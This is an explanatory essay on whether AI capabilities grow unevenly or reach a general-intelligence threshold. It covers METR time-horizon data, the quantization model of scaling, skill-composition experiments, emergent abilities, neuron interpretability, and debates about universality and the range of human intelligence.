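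Toner expects jaggedness to continue because these obstacles affect some kinds of work far more than others. Two more obstacles are hostile users, who try to trick a model into mistakes, and physical work. A scientist who advises a laboratory by video call needs only a computer for the task, but the advice draws on decades of handling equipment. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but argues that abilities will arrive at different times and that the order will matter.

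There are also good reasons to expect the weaknesses to fade. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a new model can often do tasks the previous one could not, so researchers should retest any negative finding on each new model. Developers also work on whatever is holding a system back. Mollick notes that AI improved rapidly at mathematics once it had become an obvious barrier, and that better image generation suddenly made AI much more useful for producing presentations. Toner describes the argument that AI able to automate AI research could fix its own remaining weaknesses.

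The writer Tomas Pueyo, whom Mollick cites, argues that AI ability is growing while human ability stays mostly fixed, so AI will eventually exceed human level even at the tasks it is relatively bad at. He could be right even if Toner is also right that AI stays jagged. Suppose people score 50 on two tasks, and a model scores 60 on one and 20 on the other. If both of the model's scores triple, to 180 and 60, the gap between them grows from 40 points to 120, but the model now beats people at both tasks.

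Mollick replies to Pueyo that some abilities may not improve along with the rest, and lasting memory is the main candidate. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compared models with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both scored about zero for storing long-term memories. These memory scores support Mollick's point, although both models are now old.

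### Time horizons in different fields

Another way to compare fields is by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found large differences between fields, whereas the single-scale view would fit better with similar horizons. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through web pages or screenshots.

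The horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, and METR estimated they were roughly two years behind. If the growth rates stay equal, so will the delay and the ratio between the horizons. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain much of the gap, since they were involved in about 75 per cent of failures on one of the tests.

Self-driving improved much more slowly. The measure for Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, whereas the horizon for competition mathematics doubled about every three months. At those rates, mathematics would improve a hundredfold in the time self-driving took to double. The two abilities were becoming less alike, even though both were improving exponentially.

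METR's figures for separate fields date from July 2025. Recent models have far longer horizons in software, and these are harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expected horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

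An AI system's abilities can be uneven even among tasks of similar length in related fields. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI.

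Ratios between horizons can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows a similar pattern, a fiftyfold gap in time horizon could reflect a smaller difference in ability than the ratio suggests.

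In November 2026, METR published new results and added longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern would be expected if automatic checking drives much of the progress, but the comparison does not show that this is the cause.

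### What Mollick found uneven in Claude Fable 5.2

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2. Mollick defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard. Earlier models made simple errors and invented facts, but the remaining gaps are harder to describe.

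Some of the results were excellent. Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console. The keyboard apparently had no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two programs that control it, worked out how to use it and wrote six games, all at the first attempt. When asked to start a business, Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to prepare the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

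The unevenness showed most clearly when Mollick asked for a website based on a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable gathered material on 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in the result. But he had asked for something fun, and the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

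Mollick is unsure whether the problem comes from the model, the instructions or a difference in taste, and one user's impressions of a few projects cannot show how common it is. But if Fable often fails to detect when its work is dull or unsuitable, that would limit it in business and design as well as literature. Its abilities would then divide less by subject than by whether a task requires taste and judgement.

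## Discrete skills beneath smooth averages

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that each need a different skill, and a model learns one of those skills every hour. It learns each skill suddenly, but its score rises by only 0.1 percentage points an hour, so a graph of the score looks like a straight line. A smooth average is therefore poor evidence that the skills behind it grow smoothly.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add weights and data, while some abilities seem to appear suddenly. They suggest that models learn skills in discrete units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a single fact or a procedure such as addition, and a model has either learned it or not.

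### The quantization model

The theory makes three main assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on a long list of skill units, and a model's error depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Models learn the most useful units first, which here means the ones they can use most often.
3. The frequency of use follows a power law. The *k*th unit on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^(−(*a*+1)), where *a* is a positive number.

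In the simplest version, each prediction needs only one unit, and lacking that unit always adds the same amount of error. After a model has learned the first *n* units, its remaining avoidable error is the combined frequency of the units it hasn't learned. The sum of *k*^(−(*a*+1)) over every *k* above *n* is roughly proportional to *n*^(−*a*).

The table shows this calculation for two values of *a*. Michaud and colleagues used 0.4 in an artificial test and measured about 0.083 in real language models.

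| Units learned | Share of predictions that need the latest unit (*a* = 0.4) | Avoidable error left (*a* = 0.4) | Avoidable error left (*a* = 0.083) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 31% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 13% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 5% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.00008% | 2% | 44% |

The thousandth unit is as much of a jump as the first, but it affects so few predictions that it would not be visible on a graph of the average. Each tenfold increase in units multiplies the remaining error by about 0.40 when *a* is 0.4 and by 0.83 when *a* is 0.083. When *a* is 0.083, a model would need more than 4,000 times as many units to halve its error.

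If every unit takes up the same number of weights, a model with ten times as many weights can hold ten times as many units. Extra data helps less, because a model learns a unit only after it appears some minimum number of times, and rare units seldom appear. With *a* at 0.4, ten times as much data lets a model learn only about five times as many units. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to training on a limited amount of text. Repeating the same text adds no examples of new rare skills, so a larger model may have room for units it cannot learn from its data.

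### Evidence for skill units

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had designed to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or even number. The puzzles' frequencies followed the power law, so some came up much more often than others. The error on each puzzle stayed high for a while and then dropped, generally sooner for more common puzzles, while the average error across all puzzles fell smoothly. So the mechanism works when the data has the right structure, but language might not have that structure.

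For language, the team compared models from the open Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the error dropped suddenly at one model size. On most, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens in this larger group depend on many units, much as height depends on many genes. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth learning process might be the simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

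They also looked for the units themselves. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction, then grouped tokens with similar results. In many groups, the tokens shared a recognisable rule, such as continuing a numbered list. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and the team measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

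*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for studying examples that depend on several skills. It estimates how much of the improvement on each example comes from weight changes in each of several directions. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary error curves separated the digit positions, such as units and tens. Grouping them by the new measure also identified carrying, a skill whose sudden improvement the ordinary curves had hidden. The method also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English. This is good evidence that smooth curves can hide jumps, though a method designed to find jumps cannot show that all learning happens in jumps.

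*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues criticise the theory for treating skills as independent. They gave nine models 53 simple tasks and 38 tasks that combine simple ones, and recorded when each model reached a fixed accuracy. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and one combined task was to turn it into "RUNNING".

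The models mostly learned the combined tasks after their parts, and they learned tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They learned copying first and arithmetic with several steps late. One model was trained mainly on code and another mainly on ordinary language, so the order does not depend entirely on the data. However, Liu and colleagues tested each model only about once every 20 billion tokens. Their results support a shared order of learning, but gradual and sudden learning could both produce that order.

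### How skills combine

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) treat skills as separate but let a model's competence at each rise gradually. They define competence as the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right on texts that require the skill. Most texts require several skills, such as knowing what a pronoun refers to and recognising a metaphor.

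Their theory starts from a formula that other researchers fitted to one family of models:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.61, because writers can continue a text in many reasonable ways. For a model with 7 billion weights and 140 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.10, of which 0.49 is avoidable. Ten times as many weights and tokens lower the loss by only 12 per cent, to 1.86, but halve the avoidable part, to 0.25. Arora and Goyal connect abilities to this avoidable part, which helps explain how small changes in loss, like those OpenAI published, can accompany large changes in what models can do.

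They conclude that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Roughly, a model ten times larger can handle combinations of twice as many skills equally well. A simplified calculation suggests why. If a model makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time with each skill, and the mistakes are independent, it will fail on 19 per cent of texts that need two skills. If the error rate halves to 5 per cent, it will fail on slightly less than 10 per cent of those texts, about as often as it used to fail on texts that needed one skill.

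Most combinations can't appear in the training data. For example, 10,000 skills make more than 400 trillion sets of four. A model that could handle even a tenth of them would have to combine skills in ways it had never seen. But the theory assumes that texts combine skills at random and that the formula for loss holds, so it needs a separate test.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could combine language skills. From lists of 101 skills and 100 fairly rare topics, it randomly chose *k* skills and one topic, then asked a model to write a short text on the topic using all the skills. For example, a model had to write at most two sentences about sewing that included a metaphor, a red herring (an irrelevant distraction) and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". To get full marks, a text had to use every skill, stay on topic, make sense and have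 no more than *k* − 1 sentences. GPT-4 marked the texts and the researchers spot-checked the marking. Each model had three attempts per combination.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | not tested | not tested |

Combining skills was much harder than using them separately. If GPT-4's errors on each skill were independent, its score of 94 per cent on pairs would imply about 86 per cent on sets of five, but it scored 36 per cent. The length limit accounts for some of the difference, since the model had to fit several skills into the same sentence.

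Yu and colleagues then estimated whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers. They removed the most common skills and gave no credit to texts that named a skill. GPT-4 still got full marks on 12 per cent of sets of five skills and 8 per cent of sets of six. Using a public collection of web text, they calculated that a training corpus would contain at most about 7 per cent of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic, and 0.1 per cent of those with six skills. So at least five of the 12 percentage points for sets of five, and nearly all the successes with sets of six, must have come from new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the team checked only for pairs, and that GPT-4's secret training data resembles the public text.

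A follow-up experiment suggests that models can learn combining skills as a skill in its own right. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, LLaMA-2-13B, on about 14,000 texts, most of which combined two or three literary and rhetorical skills. They then tested it on skills from other categories, such as logic and physical common sense. Its success rate at combining three of these skills rose from 4 to 37 per cent. Training on texts that each showed one skill raised it only to 5 per cent. This result is hard to reconcile with the cluster view, because practice with one group of skills improved the model's use of another.

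### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. If such abilities arrive without warning, developers cannot predict which ones their next model will have. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps result from how researchers score the tasks.

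On a 20-step task that earns credit only when every step is right, improving accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from 12 to 82 per cent. If the tester gave credit for each correct step instead, the average score would rise only from 18 to 19.8 out of 20, which would not look like a sudden new ability.

The reply explains many reported jumps, but not those that remain when testers give partial credit, such as the abrupt improvements on some of Michaud's tokens and on the pattern-copying task that Baherwani and colleagues studied. The reply also doesn't explain why accuracy per step improves. The underlying skill units could each improve smoothly, or the improvement could be an average over many units that each appeared suddenly.

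All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right way to measure usefulness. A program with one wrong step out of 20 may not run at all, so for somebody who needs working programs, a rise from 12 to 82 per cent in the share that work would be a real jump. The jump would come from the structure of the task rather than from a sudden change in the model.

Progress can also speed up when developers change their methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. One of these, Epoch's general index, has no single pass mark, so all-or-nothing scoring is unlikely to explain the whole change. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data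 from before reasoning models.

### Surges or broad progress at work

Whether AI gains abilities suddenly matters to people whose jobs depend on those abilities. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, compares two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at many tasks at once.

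The team took 6,648 tasks from a US government list of what workers do in each occupation. They kept only tasks that involved text and where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10 per cent of the time. They created 12,078 specific assignments from these, and five of 41 language models attempted each one. People with relevant work experience rated the answers from 1 to 9 in more than 60,000 evaluations. A rating of 7 or higher meant a manager would accept the answer without changes.

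Sixty per cent of answers met that standard, and 27 per cent received a 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. In METR's data on software and research tasks, which Mertens and colleagues reanalysed, it fell much more steeply. The table applies both slopes to a hypothetical model that succeeds at 60 per cent of one-hour tasks.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with the MIT slope (−0.27) | Success with METR's slope (−1.08) |
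|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, as Mertens and colleagues would expect from a rising tide. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. At this pace, models would succeed in 88 to 97 per cent of attempts by 2030, depending on task length. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

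A flat curve also makes time horizons a misleading measure of progress. An improvement that raises success on one-hour tasks from 60 to 66 per cent lengthens the time horizon tenfold with the MIT slope, but only 1.8-fold with METR's. For this reason, the MIT team prefers to measure progress by success rates, although its data implies that horizons doubled every 2.7 months.

The difference between the two slopes probably comes mainly from the tasks. METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have relatively definite answers, while the MIT tasks are more open-ended and cover far more occupations. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. But the MIT team put all the necessary information into each prompt and asked for no more than 700 words. This removed much of what makes long projects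 hard, such as working with files and adjusting to other people's replies, so success at real work could fall faster as tasks get longer than it did in the MIT tests.

Average performance can rise smoothly even when the gains on individual tasks are all-or-nothing. Suppose a model does 60 of 100 tasks perfectly and always fails at the other 40, and task length has little to do with which ones it fails. Its success rate plotted against task length would be nearly flat. If each new model then mastered another five tasks, the average would rise gently, but anyone whose job was one of those five would see AI go from useless to reliable in a single release. The MIT study is good evidence against sudden success at whole groups of tasks of similar length, but weaker evidence about individual tasks. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most of METR's tasks of similar length suggest that such sharp divisions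 are common.

### Neurons with one main job

Researchers can also look for discrete parts inside a model. A neuron in a language model is a small processing unit that produces a number, called its activation, for each token. For years, most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts and could not be understood one at a time. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued against this view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. The figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

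Two other teams reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one function or one that clearly dominates, though some have several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases.

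A neuron with one function can still be used for very different subjects. Shone and Dunlap describe one that adds the name "John" both when the topic is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the Gospel writer John. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

Larger models use more neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An ability as broad as legal reasoning must therefore depend on a very large number of parts.

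Neurons also differ from the fixed units of the quantization model. In Michaud's theory, a larger model keeps the same units as a smaller one and adds new ones. But when Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, the larger ones divided existing skills into finer ones. A small model might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Skills can be discrete without forming separate clusters of ability. In the quantization model, every skill is discrete, but all models learn the skills in the same order. A model with 2,000 skills therefore has all the skills of a model with 1,000, and the number of skills learned, *n*, is enough to rank all models. Clusters could appear only if models learned skills in different orders, for example because one company trained its model on law and another on chemistry.

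Even then, the abilities would overlap. Suppose law and chemistry each need 1,000 units and share 600 of them, such as reading and arithmetic. If models varied independently in which units they had, scores in the two subjects would correlate at about 0.6, for the same reason as in Thomson's account of overlapping mental processes. Training on the shared units would raise both scores, while training on the 400 units that only law uses would raise only the law score. Researchers can't tell how many neurons two subjects share just from knowing that each neuron has one job. They could investigate this by switching off the neurons most important for law and measuring how much worse the model becomes at chemistry.

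## Whether general intelligence begins at a threshold

On the threshold view, general intelligence begins when a model can teach itself the skills it still lacks. A model that acquires skills one at a time could still reach this point. Supporters compare it with a threshold that computers do have.

A basic pocket calculator can't play chess because it can't be reprogrammed. A programmable computer can play chess, check spelling or imitate the calculator, given the right program. Computer scientists call a machine Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. All Turing-complete machines can run the same programs because each can imitate any other. They differ only in speed and storage, so an old laptop with enough memory could run everything a supercomputer runs, though far more slowly. Universality applies this idea to minds. A universal mind could understand or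 learn anything that any other mind could, given enough time and memory.

### Ruthenis's argument

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* contains the most explicit argument that general intelligence is all-or-nothing. In outline, Ruthenis reasons as follows:

1. Some important abilities are all-or-nothing, as Turing completeness is. Mathematics can also leave only one correct way to do something. For example, a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty lead to the rules of probability.
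2. People can think about any mathematical object. They can also treat a complicated system as a simpler one, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market.
3. Mathematics can describe everything in the world, so people can in principle understand everything, with pen and paper to help when their memory runs out.
4. Any agent in a world larger than its own mind needs this ability. It has to rely on simplified descriptions, and it can't know in advance what the next one will be like, since the concepts of chemistry are no use in geopolitics.
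5. General intelligence is therefore one particular capacity, which a system either has or lacks.

Step 2 assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove, since people can't easily check whether there are things they are unable to think about. Step 5 also goes further than step 4 supports, since an agent that could model most new situations, but not all, might still do very well.

In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis divides the capacity into a way to build a model of any environment and a planner that can use any such model without practice. If someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses hears the rules and has an hour to think, they will probably notice that the centre square is valuable before they play a game. Ruthenis thinks other animals learn what to do only through experience and reward. One reader replied that nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal that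 has no language, so the example doesn't show that animals lack the planner.

Ruthenis, writing in 2023, doubted that language models had this capacity, because they seemed to fill in a vast stock of ready-made methods with the details of each problem and had made no scientific breakthroughs. In November 2026, however, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, adds that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results a month earlier, most of them from a single prompt.

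These results don't settle the matter, because Ruthenis had allowed that an AI that has read everything might make a discovery by joining two known ideas when no single person knew both, without inventing a new concept. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That could describe either a very wide recombination of known ideas or real invention.

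Ruthenis considered a test that might distinguish an AI with general intelligence from one without it. Developers would train the AI only on what people knew at some date, then ask it to make later discoveries. If those discoveries came soon after that date, recombining known ideas may be enough to pass. If they came 80 years later, nearly all people would fail too. Ruthenis also thinks that a weak general intelligence could look just like a very good system without general intelligence. This makes the threshold view hard to refute, but it also leaves little available evidence to support it.

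### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain. In *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch answered that the brain is Turing-complete, so its only physical limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both with computers. He argued that if some idea required special brain tissue, an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it. He therefore rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might understand things that people never could, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes do not.

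Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, which means they could not reliably add up a bank deposit slip. He found it hard to believe that they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, apart from people with brain damage, the difference is in what people have learned and wanted to learn. He gave the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to badly enough to learn it.

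Patel pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might treat children differently because of traits that nobody has measured. That is possible, but inherited differences in how easily people learn are a simpler explanation. Universality doesn't rule out such differences. Two people can both be capable of learning a subject in principle, even if one needs ten years and the other would need 300, which is longer than anyone lives.

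They also disagreed about animals. Patel saw a limited form of creativity in a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. Deutsch attributed the cat's behavior to a very sophisticated inherited program, and thought that even telling a story around a campfire required something the cat lacks. If Patel is right that creativity can be limited, people could have a limited form of it too.

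Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that there may be a universality threshold but doubts that crossing it makes a system powerful. He argued in 2018 that if universality is useful, developers will give up speed or other qualities to get it early. He thought developers could already build a universal system that would learn without limit, but so slowly that nobody would want it. Yudkowsky, who rejected most of Christiano's essay, found it very plausible that the first universal AI would be weaker than a person. They disagreed mainly about how quickly such an AI would improve afterwards.

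### Crossing the threshold may change little

Very simple systems can be Turing complete. One example, Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting pattern, it can carry out any computation. Several readers of Ruthenis's essay concluded that if minds have a similar threshold, it is probably very low, and that many animals and existing computer programs may have crossed it long ago. The knowledge people have accumulated through language and culture might then be what distinguishes them, and that knowledge can grow gradually.

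Ruthenis answered that Turing completeness is only a precondition, and that a general planner is useful only to a mind that already has a rich model of the world. But AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, combines universal modelling with planning, and practical approximations of it have not been especially capable.

A universal system can also need an enormous amount of computation to acquire a particular skill. Suppose a machine learns by trying every possible program until one works, and the program it needs is 100 bits long. There are about 10³⁰ programs of that length. At a trillion attempts a second, trying them all would take about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

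A sharp threshold can also depend on a trait that grows smoothly, as in the earlier example of ideas that lead to further ideas, and crossing it may change little at first. For example, a clerk might follow written instructions, using a notebook for memory and answering yes or no at each step. The clerk sometimes makes mistakes, but can repeat a step and take the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent and the clerk counts the answers correctly, the accuracy of a single attempt determines how many attempts are needed to make a step 99.9 per cent reliable.

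| Accuracy of a single attempt | Attempts needed per step |
|---|---|
| 49% | No number is enough |
| 51% | About 24,000 |
| 60% | More than 200 |
| 90% | 9 |

Above 50 per cent, the clerk can make every step as reliable as necessary by repeating it, and so carry out a program of any length, whereas below 50 per cent repetition makes each step less reliable. This is a difference in kind, but a clerk at 51 per cent is universal only in theory. Most of the improvement that an employer would notice comes gradually, between 51 and 90 per cent.

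### What people could understand of a superintelligence's work

If people are already universal, a superintelligence would be faster and more accurate than people and remember more, but it could not understand anything that people could not, in principle, understand too. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a good test of how much the qualification "in principle" matters.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. According to Torres, such checks cover whether the formal statement matches the usual one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. They don't explain the proof, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying,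 "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version of the proof in ordinary language would fill about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge first gave a figure of more than 250,000, then said it was a joke.) One person could read that in about eight years at 20 pages a day, or 82 years at two pages a day, a more realistic pace for difficult mathematics. A thousand mathematicians could read 60 pages each within weeks, but none would then understand the whole proof.

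The Riemann proof may get shorter. Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary, and mathematicians often find shorter and clearer versions of a first proof. McBurnett describes a lecture in which Terence Tao urged mathematicians to put more value on this work and less on being first. So the proof is not yet an example of something people can't understand.

Some theorems, however, have no short proof. Whatever maximum proof length a program calculates from the length of a statement, some provable statements about whole numbers have only longer proofs. Otherwise, a program could find out whether any such statement was provable by trying every proof up to the maximum, and it follows from work by Alonzo Church and Turing in 1936 that no program can do this. Some of these longer proofs will be too long for a superintelligence as well, but others could be within its reach and far beyond any person's.

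Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence is about this kind of practical difference. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent", which is nearly circular. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains more informatively that a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares this to the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability.

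Bostrom also describes speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but much faster, and collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together. Each form is suited to different tasks, but any of them could eventually build the others, so he thinks they can all indirectly do the same things, which is close to Deutsch's view.

A rough calculation shows how long doing something "indirectly" can take. A language model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token it writes. A person could do this arithmetic by hand, but at one operation a second, without sleep, the first token would take about 6,300 years. A mind a million times faster would need a little over two days.

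Even then, the person doing the arithmetic would not understand the text. Somebody who carried out a chess program's instructions by hand could beat a grandmaster without knowing why any move was good. The brain's ability to run any program therefore doesn't prove that people can understand everything. Deutsch accepts that understanding also depends on a person's knowledge and ways of thinking, but assumes that people could always acquire the right ones. If people first had to add large amounts of artificial memory and processing to their brains, the enlarged mind would understand the idea but might be unable to explain it to the person it used to be.

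### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to threaten the idea of general intelligence. According to these theorems, no method of learning or searching is better than any other when its results are averaged equally over all possible problems. For example, suppose a system sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. Any first two digits are followed by 0 in one of the eight possible strings and by 1 in another, so every rule for guessing, such as repeating the last digit or switching it, gets exactly four of the eight right.

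The theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight. If each digit matches the one before it 90 per cent of the time, predicting a repeat is right 90 per cent of the time and predicting a change only 10 per cent. Real environments have this kind of structure. Objects usually stay where they are, and the same physical laws apply everywhere. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence also avoids the theorem, by giving simple environments more weight.

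Seemingly unrelated tasks can also depend on the same mental process. Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain and thinks that steering a ship, forging metal and fighting with a spear have little in common. All three require correcting movements as they happen, which researchers associate with a part of the brain called the cerebellum. A better cerebellum could improve all three skills.

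The structure of the world therefore makes broad ability possible without creating a threshold, and it leaves every mind with weaknesses. Yudkowsky points out that people learn to walk much more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively simpler. But he denies that such gaps make all minds equally limited. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas a person can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. An AI that could rewrite its own code might be more general than people, just as people are more general than bees and beavers.

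### How wide the human range is

If general intelligence were a single capacity that all healthy adults share, one might expect the differences between them to be small. Yudkowsky drew a scale on which a "village idiot" and Einstein are close together, with chimpanzees and mice far below. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with everything below it, at least in performance on tasks people care about. In one year of the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and somebody scored 100. William Shockley's 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

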